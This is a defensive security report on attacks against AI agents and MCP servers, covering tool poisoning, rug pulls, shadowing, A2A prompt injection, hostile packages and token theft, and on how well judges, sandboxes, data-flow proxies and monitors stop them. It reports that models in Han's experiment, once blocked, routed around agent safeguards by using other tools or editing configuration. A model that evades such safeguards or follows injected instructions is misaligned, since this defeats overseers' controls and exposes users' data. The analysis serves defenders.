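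Both judges in the table are Anthropic models, but using another company's model for the second check made little difference. A DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with those of the Anthropic and OpenAI judges about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that models from different companies make the same mistakes because they are trained on overlapping public data, may descend from common base models, and are evaluated on the same test suites. They may also all judge against the same specification, and if it is wrong, adding judges doesn't help. Combining models still has some value. In an experiment by Ron and colleagues that the paper cites, majority voting among three versions of agent-written software cut average failures from about 387 to 131.

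Some actions are also hard for any model to judge. Yang estimates that this difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared failures, depending on the method, and can't identify the cause of the rest.

Improving one check doesn't necessarily improve the whole set of checks. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule list on its own missed a fifth fewer actions, but the new rules caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. A buyer who compared only the two rule lists would have paid for an improvement that didn't help the rules and judges together catch more.

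The good result for rules plus a judge has limits too. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar set about cloud and build systems, and on another team's collection of risky shell commands, the rules' failures overlapped noticeably with the judges'. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks, whereas a real attacker could write an action that matches no rule. Each check also examined only one action at a time, so a chain of individually permitted calls, like those in STAC, could get past all of them.

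Conventional security tools can also share a blind spot, so a company with three of them might count three layers when one way of launching a server gets past them all. Help Net Security explains why three such tools missed the deprecated MCP servers that agents installed in Glow Labs' transcripts. The agents launched the servers through npx, npm's fetch-and-run tool. To software that monitors the computer, this looked like a trusted program routinely installing a public package. Dependency scanners had no dependency file to read, and the flaws had no entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. The software inventory had no installed application to list.

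### One pinned server, 15 sets of dependencies

Pinning, or telling the launcher to run one exact version, is a common defence against hostile updates. In November 2026, James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight reported how pinning had worked on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. One MCP server pinned to a single release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had touched its configuration, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles a common type of access token, and the MCP developer kit.

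The assistants started their servers with uvx, a tool that downloads a Python package and runs it. The configuration named an exact release, but a release often lists the packages it needs without their exact versions. The developers of one community server had also supplied a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency, but uvx did not use it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose the versions of about 60 packages again from PyPI.

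Rebuilds were much less frequent than launches. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a cached environment, and the cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. The hostile LiteLLM releases were on PyPI for about two and a half hours. If a server depended on such a package and its rebuild times were unrelated to the attack, a given machine would have roughly a 5% chance of rebuilding during that window. On average, about five out of 100 such machines would install the hostile version, even though the server was correctly pinned on all of them.

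Those machines may be valuable targets. In one week, the servers on Corelight's workstation connected more than 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including the firewall. A hostile dependency would run with the same access.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each install or image build. Lagermann says every administrator he has spoken to used at least one such server, but that is an informal sample.

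The company's fix worked in its own test. The team froze five servers by pinning each to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, launching it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time. But freezing blocks security fixes. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Someone has to keep checking frozen servers for flaws, and Lagermann's own servers get a review every night.

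Corelight found no hostile code among the changing packages, so the study shows drift rather than an attack. It also comes from one vendor's lab. *ProbeID* (2026) offers some independent support. In its tests of pinned MCP servers, an unpinned library caused some responses to change, though only in error messages. Servers also change the tools they offer. In a census of 21,643 MCP servers, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that half of those with several versions had changed what they advertised to clients, and two in five had done so silently. A rug pull exploits the same weakness in one-time review, but changes are too common for a reviewer to treat each one as a sign of an attack.

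### AsyncAPI: valid provenance and no install script

AsyncAPI is a specification for software that communicates through messages, and the project behind it publishes widely used npm packages. In July 2026 an attacker got past two popular defences against hostile packages, blocking install scripts and checking provenance. The project's post-mortem gives most of the sequence, and Microsoft (2026) fills in some details:

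1. At 05:04 UTC on 14 July, someone began flooding one of the project's repositories with junk pull requests. Four minutes later, the attacker added one that contained an exploit.
2. A workflow that builds documentation previews ran the attacker's code with access to the project's secrets. AsyncAPI says the code stole a token for asyncapi-bot, an automation account with administrative rights across the organisation's repositories.
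3. At 06:58 the attacker used the bot's account to push hostile code to a release branch. The project's own release workflow published three infected packages at about 07:10.
4. The attacker used the same account to change a second repository, whose workflow published two more hostile versions at 08:06 and 08:30.
5. By 11:18, npm had removed all five versions.

Microsoft is more cautious about the second step. The logs show that the vulnerable workflow processed the hostile pull request and that the bot's account later pushed the code, but they don't show how the attacker got the credential. Theft through the workflow is still by far the most likely explanation.

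The packages had no install scripts. The hostile code ran when a program imported the package, so telling npm to ignore scripts didn't stop it. Semgrep's *Miasma v3 Hit 4 AsyncAPI Packages* (2026) points out that blocking scripts still narrowed the damage, because code in an install script runs on every machine that installs the package, while code that waits for an import runs only where a program uses it. Semgrep also takes the attack as a sign that npm's default blocking of scripts is changing how attackers work. That may be true, but SANDWORM_MODE had already used imports in February, and we can't tell the attacker's reason from this choice alone.

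According to the post-mortem, the attacker apparently got the push credential through a malicious pull request. This undercuts Semgrep's further argument that attackers now face a harder job because this attack needed a compromised push credential rather than a malicious pull request.

All five versions carried valid provenance that accurately named the repositories, commits and workflows, but nobody had authorised the commits. AsyncAPI had already moved to trusted publishing, but that didn't help because the attacker stole no npm credentials, as Raj and Misal note in *How Unprotected Release Branches Let Attackers Compromise AsyncAPI* (2026). The hostile TanStack releases had carried valid provenance too. So did at least 32 Red Hat packages in June, after an attacker took over an employee's GitHub account, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

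AsyncAPI protected its releases with code review, branch rules, trusted publishing and provenance. But the branch rules did not apply to administrative accounts, and the release workflow had no approval step. Anyone with the bot's token could push code without a review, and the later controls treated that code as legitimate. This is an example of the last row of the table, and the common cause was one stolen token.

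The junk pull requests targeted another shared resource, the maintainers' attention. The maintainers found the exploit among these requests at 06:09, 49 minutes before the first hostile push, but they didn't remove the bot's administrative rights until 08:40, after all five versions had been released.

Microsoft found that the malware contained modules for stealing credentials, spreading to other packages and poisoning AI tools, but that they were switched off. The attacker could have turned them on later, because the malware installed itself permanently and accepted remote commands.

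### The case for one strong control

In hindsight, one fix would have stopped the AsyncAPI attack. A contributor had proposed a change to the vulnerable workflow on 17 May, and it was still waiting for review when the attacker struck. Blocking any step that a chain depends on will break the chain, but defenders have to choose which step to block before they know which route the attacker will take. A single control is therefore most useful at a step that every route has to cross.

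With the earlier numbers, a control that cut such a step's probability of success to 0.01 would reduce the chain's success rate to 0.5%, a fifth of the rate that four independent weak controls would leave. Its advantage would be larger if the weak controls tended to fail together.

Keeping the token away from the agent comes close to being a single fix for attacks that depend on stealing one. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare that includes a credential proxy. This is a separate program that handles secrets so that the agent never sees them and can't leak them, even if the model follows every hostile instruction. The design also includes instructions that help the model recognise untrusted text, but the paper calls these the "most brittle" of its four layers because they rely on the model's cooperation. Adding more instructions would therefore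 be a poor substitute for the proxy.

The proxy doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the account through the agent. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attacker never needed the user's login because the trusted server sent the stolen messages. Denying the agent permission to send messages would have stopped the attack, but the user had installed the server partly to send messages. *Caging the Agents* therefore adds limits on where the agent can send data and a sandbox around the code it runs.

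Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. Without a safeguard, their first attack method succeeded 74% of the time. A separate model trained to spot harmful text cut that to 3%, another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A second attack method, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the strongest safeguard 19% of the time. Someone who had seen only the first results could reasonably have kept that safeguard and dropped the rest, without knowing about this weakness. The percentages don't carry over to agents, because these were attacks on a chatbot running an old model rather than on an agent's tools, but choosing a control from its results against a single attacker is risky for agents too.

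Extra layers also stop legitimate work, because harmless actions have to pass every check too. If four checks each wrongly stop 5% of harmless actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop about 19%. The same independence that makes layers effective against attackers makes false alarms more common. In one severe case, Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, when measurements of the individual safeguards had suggested 60%.

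Sending doubtful actions to a person avoids some of those refusals but takes the reviewer's time. One judge in Yang's study referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate would be 1.4% if the reviewer stopped all 47 and 9.8% if the reviewer approved them all without reading, which is only slightly better than the next-best judge's 10.9%.

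## Which defences cover which steps, and what has each been shown to stop?

Every extra control takes time or blocks some legitimate work, so defenders need to know which steps each one acts on and how good the evidence for it is. Researchers have tested a few of these controls against attacks. The best way to judge the others is to work out what they would have done in the attacks already described.

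### At install: waiting, locking and mirroring

The first chance to stop a hostile package is when a machine fetches it. A company can set its package manager to refuse any release younger than, say, a day or a week, so that someone has time to find and remove a bad one. The known cases suggest how much that would have helped:

| Hostile release | How long it was available | Avoided by a one-day wait? | Avoided by a one-week wait? |
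|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM | About two and a half hours | Yes | Yes |
| AsyncAPI's packages | Up to about four hours | Yes | Yes |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Eight hours | Yes | Yes |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | About a week | No | Borderline |
| The altered Paperclip skills | 22 days | No | No |

The table probably makes waiting look more effective than it is, because it can't include hostile releases that nobody has noticed. Waiting also works only if someone examines the release in the meantime. This can happen before anyone is harmed, because many security firms scan new packages automatically.

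The rule also delays security fixes, so a company needs a way to let urgent ones through. It also has to cover every route by which code can arrive or change. A plugin that updates itself, like the one that began UNC6426's attack, may not follow the package manager's settings. A skill can change without a new release, in which case the rule doesn't apply.

With hash-locking, the installer rejects any file that doesn't match a recorded hash. It uses the kind of lock file that kept Corelight's frozen servers from drifting, but it also means missing updates. A machine locked to clean versions would not have installed the malicious LiteLLM releases while the lock stayed unchanged. Naming a specific commit instead of a version tag protects CI workflows in the same way. When TeamPCP moved the tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, a workflow that named a commit would have kept running the old code. A matching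 hash doesn't show that the recorded version is safe, so hash-locking should be combined with a wait or a review before each update.

An internal mirror is a company's own copy of a public registry. If it contains only packages that staff have approved, and machines can't reach the public registry, an agent that picks a lookalike name or an abandoned server from memory can't install it. A mirror that copies new releases automatically gives much less protection, because it copies the hostile ones too. The NSA similarly recommends that companies run MCP servers locally where possible and list them in an internal registry after their strictest code review. That review takes skilled staff, and developers have to wait for it.

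### At connection: which servers, which definitions, which context

An approved server list limits which servers the host may start. The list should specify each server's full command and arguments, since the Flowise case showed that a list of permitted program names achieves little. The user's own programs must also be unable to edit it. SANDWORM_MODE had the user's rights when it added its server to five assistants' configurations, so it could also have added the server to an ordinary list in the user's home folder. A list that administrators control would have blocked that server and the one that Copilot wrote into Claude Code's configuration in Rehberger's demonstration.

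Somebody still has to decide what goes on the list, and scanners can help. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses fixed rules to find known flaws and language models to audit server code and skills. Yang and colleagues designed it to treat everything it audits as untrusted, because hostile text in a server's files could misdirect the auditing model too. Any check at approval also covers only what the server offers that day. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of where MCP defences belong, gives the example of a rug pull, in which a tool turns hostile after approval. The registry can check the tool's description and declared interface, but only the host is in a position to detect the later change.

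A host can detect changes to a tool's definition by comparing hashes, and withhold a changed tool from the model until the user approves the new text. In the August 2026 campaign, the server changed its descriptions after three tool calls, so the host would have to compare hashes every time it received definitions, not just at startup, to catch the change. Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan, one of the products in Rostamzadeh and colleagues' study, already includes this kind of pinning.

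Hashing doesn't help if the description was hostile when the user approved it, or if the attacker changes only the server's code, as in postmark-mcp. It can also produce many prompts because servers change often, and users who see many harmless changes will start approving them by habit. Showing only the changed words would make each prompt easier to judge.

Keeping servers of unequal trust in separate contexts is a more thorough defence against shadowing. The agent would use the fact-of-the-day server in one session and WhatsApp in another, so the first server's description would never be in the model's context when it writes messages. This follows from how shadowing works and doesn't depend on the model recognising hostile text. However, the user can no longer combine the two servers' tools in one request. Results passed from one session to the other can also carry hostile text, unless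 the program passes only fixed fields such as a date or a number.

### Labels and built-in blocks: 900 attacks sorted by layer

Developers who can't separate contexts can label untrusted text instead. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) tested such labels and also measured how often the agent's software stopped an attack after the model had complied with it. An ordinary success rate doesn't show whether the model resisted an attack or the software blocked it.

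The attacks used Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one agent send another a task. The attacking agent had a valid login and tried to get the target agent to install a small program on the target's machine. Once running, the program took commands directly from the attacker and sent back files, so the target agent's defences no longer mattered.

Han ran three versions of this attack against three agents, Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each paired with five models from Chinese companies. Han repeated each combination 20 times, for 900 runs in total. A gateway between agent and model recorded everything the two exchanged. An AI judge classified the outcomes, and a person settled the 94 cases in which the judge's two verdicts differed or it couldn't decide.

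| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model did part of the harmful task, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model went along, but the agent's software blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The models stopped nearly two-thirds of the attacks. In the remaining 325 runs, the agents' software blocked only one in four. Han found from the recorded traffic that the software stopped so few because the model, once blocked, often tried another way to do the same thing. For example, when Hermes refused to write a file outside a permitted folder, the model wrote it through the terminal. When OpenClaw blocked a command, the model edited the configuration file directly.

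Built-in blocks could still stop an attack when the model complied. In one attack, Kimi K2.7 Code complied in every OpenClaw run, but OpenClaw's software stopped every attempt. The same attack with the same model succeeded in every Claude Code run. Only one of the 15 combinations of software and model, OpenClaw with GLM-5.3, resisted all three attacks.

Overall success rates were 12% for Hermes, 24% for OpenClaw and 45% for Claude Code. These are poor guides to the products as people normally use them. Claude Code was running other companies' models instead of Claude, and it has no A2A support of its own, so its incoming messages carried no label at all. Hermes put a warning in front of each A2A message, and Han tested how much that warning mattered. The follow-up tests had 20 runs per condition:

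| What Han changed in Hermes | Success without the warning | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on messages from other agents | 60% | 0% |
| Warning on a planted hostile tool | 95% | 0% |
| Warning on memory left by an earlier successful attack | 35% | 0% |

These are large effects for a few lines of text, but Han chose combinations in which the effect would be easy to see. The first warning labels the source and also tells the model not to follow embedded instructions or disclose secrets. The neutral version dropped both orders, so the test can't separate the effect of knowing a message's source from the effect of being told how to treat it. All the runs were attacks, so the test doesn't show how often the warnings would make an agent refuse legitimate work.

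Han also kept the attack procedures fixed for consistency, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the target's replies. This matters for text-based defences, as the STAC tests of defence prompts showed. Labels are easy enough to add that they are worth using, but they can't be relied on to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

### At execution: sandboxes and limits on outbound connections

The retries in Han's experiment show that a restriction has to cover more than one tool, because the model can otherwise do the same thing through another. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a separate machine, limits which files and programs the whole process can reach, whichever tool the model tries. It applies equally to hostile packages that never involve a model. The clearest evidence that sandboxing works is that OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm, though that result covers only one product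 and one worm.

People leave sandboxes off because they interfere with changing files, running programs and installing software, which are largely what make a coding agent useful. If a sandbox contains the project, hostile code inside it can still read any secrets stored in the project.

Limits on outbound connections are meant to keep those secrets from leaving. The administrator lists the addresses a process may contact and blocks the rest. Such a list would have stopped the agent-framework malware from sending credentials to a public service for inspecting web requests, which few build machines have any reason to contact. It would also have stopped the altered Paperclip skills from downloading their program from the attacker's server.

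An attacker can get around a network allowlist by using a service that is on it. TeamPCP's malware in the Trivy action used GitHub as its fallback, and a GitHub workflow has to be able to contact GitHub. postmark-mcp sent its blind copies through Postmark, and the WhatsApp attack used WhatsApp. In those cases the data went through a legitimate service to the wrong recipient or account, which a network filter usually can't detect.

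### At identity: less to steal, and less to do with it

Short-lived tokens with narrow rights reduce what an attacker gains at the third step and how far they can go at the fourth. According to the NSA, for example, users give the GitHub MCP server blanket access to act for them across public and private repositories. If the token had been limited to the public repository, the agent that read the hostile GitHub issue would have had no private data to copy, even if it followed the issue's instructions.

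MCP's token rules cover only part of this. The NSA noted in May 2026 that the core specification recommends token expiry and rotation but requires neither, and that it doesn't specify how to revoke a token. The specification also has no way for a client and server to exchange role-based permissions when they connect. A company that wants narrow, short-lived access has to arrange it with each service behind the server. Some services don't offer permissions as narrow as the task requires, as with Cline's publishing tokens.

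The credential proxy described in the previous section protects the token from a misdirected model and also stops hostile code in the agent's environment from copying the token, provided that code can't break into the proxy. Neither a proxy nor a short token lifetime prevents immediate misuse, so a separate approval is worth the delay for powerful actions such as publishing a release.

### Rules on where data may go

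The controls described so far each check one package, server, process or account, and none deals well with a series of permitted actions that together do harm. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed for this problem. In its example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent is allowed to take each of these steps, but together they send salary data outside the company.

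ChainCaps gives every piece of data a budget, the set of places it may still go. When a tool combines several inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output's budget B(y) is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the most that tool t may pass on and ∩ means "only what all of these allow". Suppose the salary file may go to the user's screen or the finance folder, and the web figures may go to either of those or into an email. The summary may then go to the screen or the folder, whatever the model does with it in between. Before any call that has an outside effect, ChainCaps checks the budgets of everything that contributed to the call. Because budgets can only shrink, no series of permitted calls can send data somewhere that its original source didn't allow, unless someone signs a one-time exception.

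The software is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither has to change. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, three times per model:

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
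| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used either the command line, for example by writing a script that ran later, or indirect injection. The proxy monitors MCP calls but not everything a shell does afterwards, so Jiang and colleagues suggest combining it with checks by the operating system or on the network.

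The results partly follow from the set-up. An attack counted as successful when data reached a place outside its budget, which is the rule ChainCaps enforces, and experts had written the budgets. Someone has to write a manifest for each tool, stating where its data may go and what the tool can do. In a separate test, expert manifests blocked every attack, and manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9%. Naive ones blocked 27.3% and let only half the harmless tasks finish. The figures of 90.9% and 27.3% correspond to 10 and 3 attacks out of 11, so the test may have been small, but the drop is still large. A company that installs ChainCaps without writing its manifests carefully could get little protection and many failed tasks.

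The researchers also replayed recorded runs through simplified versions of two earlier defences. On the Sonnet 4 runs, ChainCaps blocked 58.9% of attacks, against 16.7% for Fides, which labels data by sensitivity, and 8.3% for PFI, which isolates each tool call. The ChainCaps figure looks low beside the live results, but it would be consistent with a percentage of all 168 attack runs per model, which would include runs in which the agent never reached the harmful call. The comparison did not test the complete Fides and PFI systems.

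In the WhatsApp demonstration, ChainCaps would have blocked the attacker's message if the manifest allowed chat lists to go only to the user's screen, even though the model had followed the hostile text and the user had approved the call. But the proxy can't detect which parts of its context a model used, so it applies the chat list's limits to everything the model writes afterwards and would also block a legitimate message in the same session. On a set of difficult harmless tasks, the proxy wrongly intervened in 45% of cases, and in 20% when the researchers reset the context between tasks.

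ChainCaps does not stop a server whose tools behave differently from their descriptions. postmark-mcp added the blind copy inside the server, so its sending tool would have looked like any other to the proxy. Jiang and colleagues therefore exclude compromised servers from their claims.

ChainCaps also blocked all 14 adaptive attacks that its own developers tried, including attempts to launder a budget and to misuse the signed exceptions. This is useful evidence because the attackers knew the defence, but 14 attempts is a small sample. If one such attack in ten succeeded on average, all 14 would still be blocked about 23% of the time.

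### Watching the sequence of calls

Monitoring looks for a suspicious order of events instead of setting limits in advance. In July 2026, Narayan and colleagues proposed doing this with ChainWatch, another proxy between the agent and its servers. Nobody has run the design, but the researchers traced five attack scenarios through it on paper, using values they assigned themselves.

ChainWatch would turn each tool call into 20 numbers that record, for example, whether the call reads or sends data, whether it uses the result of an earlier call, and whether the tool's definition has changed. A hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring hidden states from visible events, would then assign the call to one of six attack stages. Five rules would check the latest ten calls. One would block a call when sensitive data is read and then sent out within five calls, and another would block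 a call when a configuration changes late in a suspected attack. The other three would only warn a person.

The paper traces are weaker evidence than they seem. The WhatsApp scenario differs from the real demonstration. In the scenario, the fact-of-the-day tool runs again after its description changes, and then a tool redirects all the user's messages. In the demonstration, the fact tool never ran after the change, and the harmful call was an ordinary request to send a message. The scenario also ends in a critical alert, although the only rule it triggers issues warnings.

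False alarms would be a harder problem for a working version of ChainWatch, because email assistants and coding agents routinely read something and then send it. CrowdStrike had similar trouble telling SANDWORM_MODE's behaviour from normal activity. An attacker could also evade detection by spreading the steps over more than ten calls, or by using malware that reads token files directly, without making tool calls. Narayan and colleagues say that they need labelled recordings of multi-step attacks to set the thresholds, and that no existing benchmark provides them.

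### What existing products leave uncovered

Rostamzadeh and colleagues assessed 13 existing MCP defences against 49 types of attack. They assigned each attack to one of six layers: the model, the host, the client, the server, the network connection, and the registries and supply chain. They then judged from each defence's design whether it could reasonably detect, block or limit the attack. They didn't run the defences, so "covered" means only that a defence is in the right place to help.

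By that measure, 11 of the 13 defences address tool poisoning. None addresses hostile messages between agents, or attacks that plant misleading results to divert an agent's sequence of calls. This contrast supports the paper's main point that developers put defences where tools are easiest to inspect.

The study's finer details are unreliable. The text says only one product gives any protection at the network layer, but the summary table gives two others 25% each. The summary table shows Stacklok's ToolHive covering every registry attack, while the detailed table shows it covering none. The study also describes registries as one of the best protected layers in one passage and as a persistent gap in others. (It uses "tool shadowing" to mean a lookalike tool.) The study is a reasonable checklist for finding layers a company has forgotten, but its percentages are too inconsistent to be a basis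 for choosing a product.

### What official guidance asks for

MCP's documentation leaves most of these controls to developers. The NSA quotes the documentation's statement that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The NSA also argues that fixing individual interfaces or endpoints won't be enough, because a wrong assumption at one stage can become exploitable at another.

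On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarises it as advice to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, and enforce strict privileges, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. Later Australian advice also recommends checking third-party tools and dependencies before deployment, and isolating agents, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

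Restricting tasks and privileges is the best-supported advice, because it limits the damage even when the model follows hostile text or a package turns out to be malicious. Human oversight is weaker than it sounds if it means approving individual calls, as the postmark-mcp and WhatsApp cases showed.

### The defences against the four steps

In the table, "tested" means researchers measured the defence against attacks. "Argued" means the case for the defence is based on how it works or on what it would have done in past attacks, and "untested" means the design has not been run. A dash means the defence does little at that step.

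| Defence | Install | Misdirection | Token theft | Lateral movement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Argued | – | – | – | Hostile releases that stay unnoticed |
| Hash-locked dependencies | Argued | – | – | – | A hostile version that is already locked |
| Internal mirror | Argued | – | – | – | Automatic copying of new releases |
| Approved server list | Argued | – | – | Argued, for planted configuration | An approved server that turns hostile |
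| Hashed tool definitions | – | Argued | – | – | Text that was hostile from the start, and changes in code |
| Separate contexts | – | Argued | – | Argued, for hostile text | Results passed between contexts |
| Warnings on untrusted text | – | Tested, fixed attacks only | – | Tested, for messages between agents | Attackers who adapt their wording |
| Blocks inside the agent's tools | – | Tested, stopped one in four | – | – | Another tool that does the same thing |
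| Sandbox | Argued | – | Argued | Tested on one worm | Secrets inside the sandbox |
| Outbound limits | Argued, for later downloads | – | Argued | Argued | Theft through permitted services |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | – | – | Argued | Argued | Immediate use within the token's rights |
| Credential proxy | – | – | Argued | Argued | Misuse of the account through the proxy |
| Data-flow rules (ChainCaps) | – | Tested, including 14 adaptive attacks | Tested, for data that passes through tools | – | Poor manifests, dishonest servers and shell commands |
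| Call-sequence monitoring (ChainWatch) | – | Untested | Untested | Untested | False alarms, and malware that makes no tool calls |

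## What has to be done once one step is discovered?

People usually discover an attack chain partway through. A scanner flags a package, or a developer finds an unfamiliar server in a settings file, and by then the attacker may have completed the other steps. Deleting the package or server stops that code but often does little to stop the rest of the attack.

The security firm CloudSEK, quoted by Business Standard, warns that copied credentials can remain usable for weeks or months after a package disappears.

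The malware may also have left parts of itself outside the package. StepSecurity ran a hostile version of the Python package mrmustard in a sandbox and found that it installed a job that ran every 15 minutes, a shell startup hook and a file that Python loads whenever it starts. Hive Pro notes that Mini Shai-Hulud's hooks in Claude Code and VS Code also survive uninstalling the npm package. The agent-framework stealer stayed active only while its files were in Python's package folder, according to IT-Administrator. But its two hostile versions used different file names, and Read warns that a search for the first version's names misses the second.

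Other projects may contain the malicious code by then, because worms such as Mini Shai-Hulud also infect the packages that a victim maintains. A related worm spread in August 2026 after an attacker took over the account behind keyv and cacheable, two groups of caching libraries on npm. Marinho (2026) reports in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that it grew from about ten packages to several hundred within hours. Few victims had chosen to install keyv. It was usually a dependency three levels below eslint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript, so companies had to search their full lock files, not just the packages their developers had asked for.

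### The order of the response

The safest general order is this:

1. Isolate the machine from the network before starting the affected interpreter, editor or agent again. Starting it may run the malware, and a disconnected machine can't send out more secrets.
2. Preserve records, including the hostile files, the agent's settings and any logs. Cleaning destroys evidence of what the attacker took and when.
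3. Find and remove persistence. Otherwise the malware can collect the new credentials.
4. Revoke the old credentials and create new ones from a clean machine.
5. Review the identities that can issue new tokens. An attacker who can still request tokens doesn't need the old passwords and keys.
6. Search published packages and connected services for changes the owner did not make. Revoking a token doesn't undo what someone did with it.

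Running pip on an affected machine starts the stealer again, because pip is a Python program. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* tells readers to start by displaying the installed version with pip, which triggers the stealer, as does uninstalling the package with pip. StepSecurity advises isolating the machine before running Python or pip, Help Net Security reports. People can normally read the version number from a folder name on disk without starting Python.

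Opening an infected project is risky for the same reason. The keyv repository contained hooks that ran the malware when someone opened the cloned folder in Claude Code or VS Code. Marinho points out that the hooks could infect a security engineer who cloned the repository to investigate, or a coding agent that opened it to take a look.

An isolated machine should stay switched on, because its memory may contain evidence. Some evidence on disk is also short-lived. The keyv malware installed a program that checked whether a stolen token still worked and deleted itself after about 24 hours. One of the program's files recorded when it had started, which helps investigators work out how long the attacker had access. If they first check the machine two days later, the absence of these files doesn't prove that it was clean.

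Marinho recommends rebuilding CI machines, and any other machine known to have run the malware, because a published list of hostile files may be incomplete. Searching for persistence before a rebuild is still worthwhile because it can reveal which other projects and machines to check. It also helps prevent someone from restoring a hostile hook along with the developer's old settings.

### Whether to revoke first

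Advice conflicts on when to revoke credentials. The NHI Management Group tells companies to revoke or expire affected credentials first, then issue short-lived replacements only to systems they have verified. Fast revocation limits what a thief can do, and Grafana's experience shows the danger of leaving even one token active. Marinho agrees that revoking first has been right in almost every supply chain incident he has worked on.

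He makes an exception for keyv because its token monitor runs a command that the attacker supplies remotely and can change, so nobody can predict what revoking the token will do. The May version of Mini Shai-Hulud, by contrast, tried to delete the user's home folder.

Accounts of the May malware disagree about which token it monitored. The Hacker News calls it an npm token, but reports that the malware checked it at a GitHub address, where an npm token wouldn't work. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, which includes an analysis of the code, describes a GitHub token, which fits the address. A developer who followed the npm description might have avoided revoking their npm tokens but triggered the deletion by revoking the GitHub one.

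Isolating the machine resolves most of the conflict. The monitor acts when GitHub returns an error, and a disconnected machine gets no response. Someone can therefore revoke the token from another machine, as long as the infected one stays offline until the monitor is removed. Marinho and Hive Pro still put cleaning before revocation. That order is safer if another infected machine might be online with the same token, but it leaves the thief with a working token for longer. If the company has found and isolated every affected machine, it has little reason to wait.

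The decision is harder when a company doesn't know which machines are infected. Infinum, a software company, faced this in May. Its security staff first told all engineers not to revoke tokens or stop processes on their own machines. They then used the company's device-management system to search every machine at once for a file the malware leaves behind. They found no infections. If they had, they planned to isolate the affected machines, copy their disks and only then replace credentials. Infinum's code analysis describes only a revoked token as the trigger, so telling people not to stop processes was probably a precaution.

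The owner may not control when a token is revoked. In November 2025, PyPI (2025) found some of its users' credentials in repositories compromised by an earlier Shai-Hulud attack and revoked them as a precaution, without evidence of misuse. If a service revoked a token that malware was monitoring, it could trigger the malware before the owner had finished investigating. This is another reason to isolate a suspect machine within minutes.

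Mitiga's demonstration showed that an attacker can also capture the replacement token. Revoking the old token early would still have helped, but the victim needed to create the new one on a clean machine.

### What StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket recommend

All three firms analysed agent-framework, but the Socket advice compared here is for the MemTensor packages, as reported by SC Media. A dash means the reported advice doesn't mention the point.

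| Part of the response | StepSecurity, agent-framework | OX Security, agent-framework | Socket, MemTensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before touching the package | Isolate the machine, and don't run Python or pip | – | – |
| The machine | Rebuild from a clean base | – | Uninstall the package, end its processes and delete leftover folders |
| Stored secrets | Replace them | Treat every secret reachable from the machine as compromised | Replace every secret reachable from the user's home folder |
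| Identities that issue tokens | Review their permissions and the services that trust them | – | – |
| Other systems | – | – | Check logs for contact with the attacker's domain, and check the victim's own packages for unexpected releases |

The clearest difference is whether to rebuild the machine or clean it. Cleaning is faster, but it works only if investigators know everything the malware changed. Socket read the MemTensor malware without running it, so rebuilding, as StepSecurity advises, would be safer there too. Socket's advice to check the victim's own packages would in turn help agent-framework users, because the stealer in that attack also took package registry credentials.

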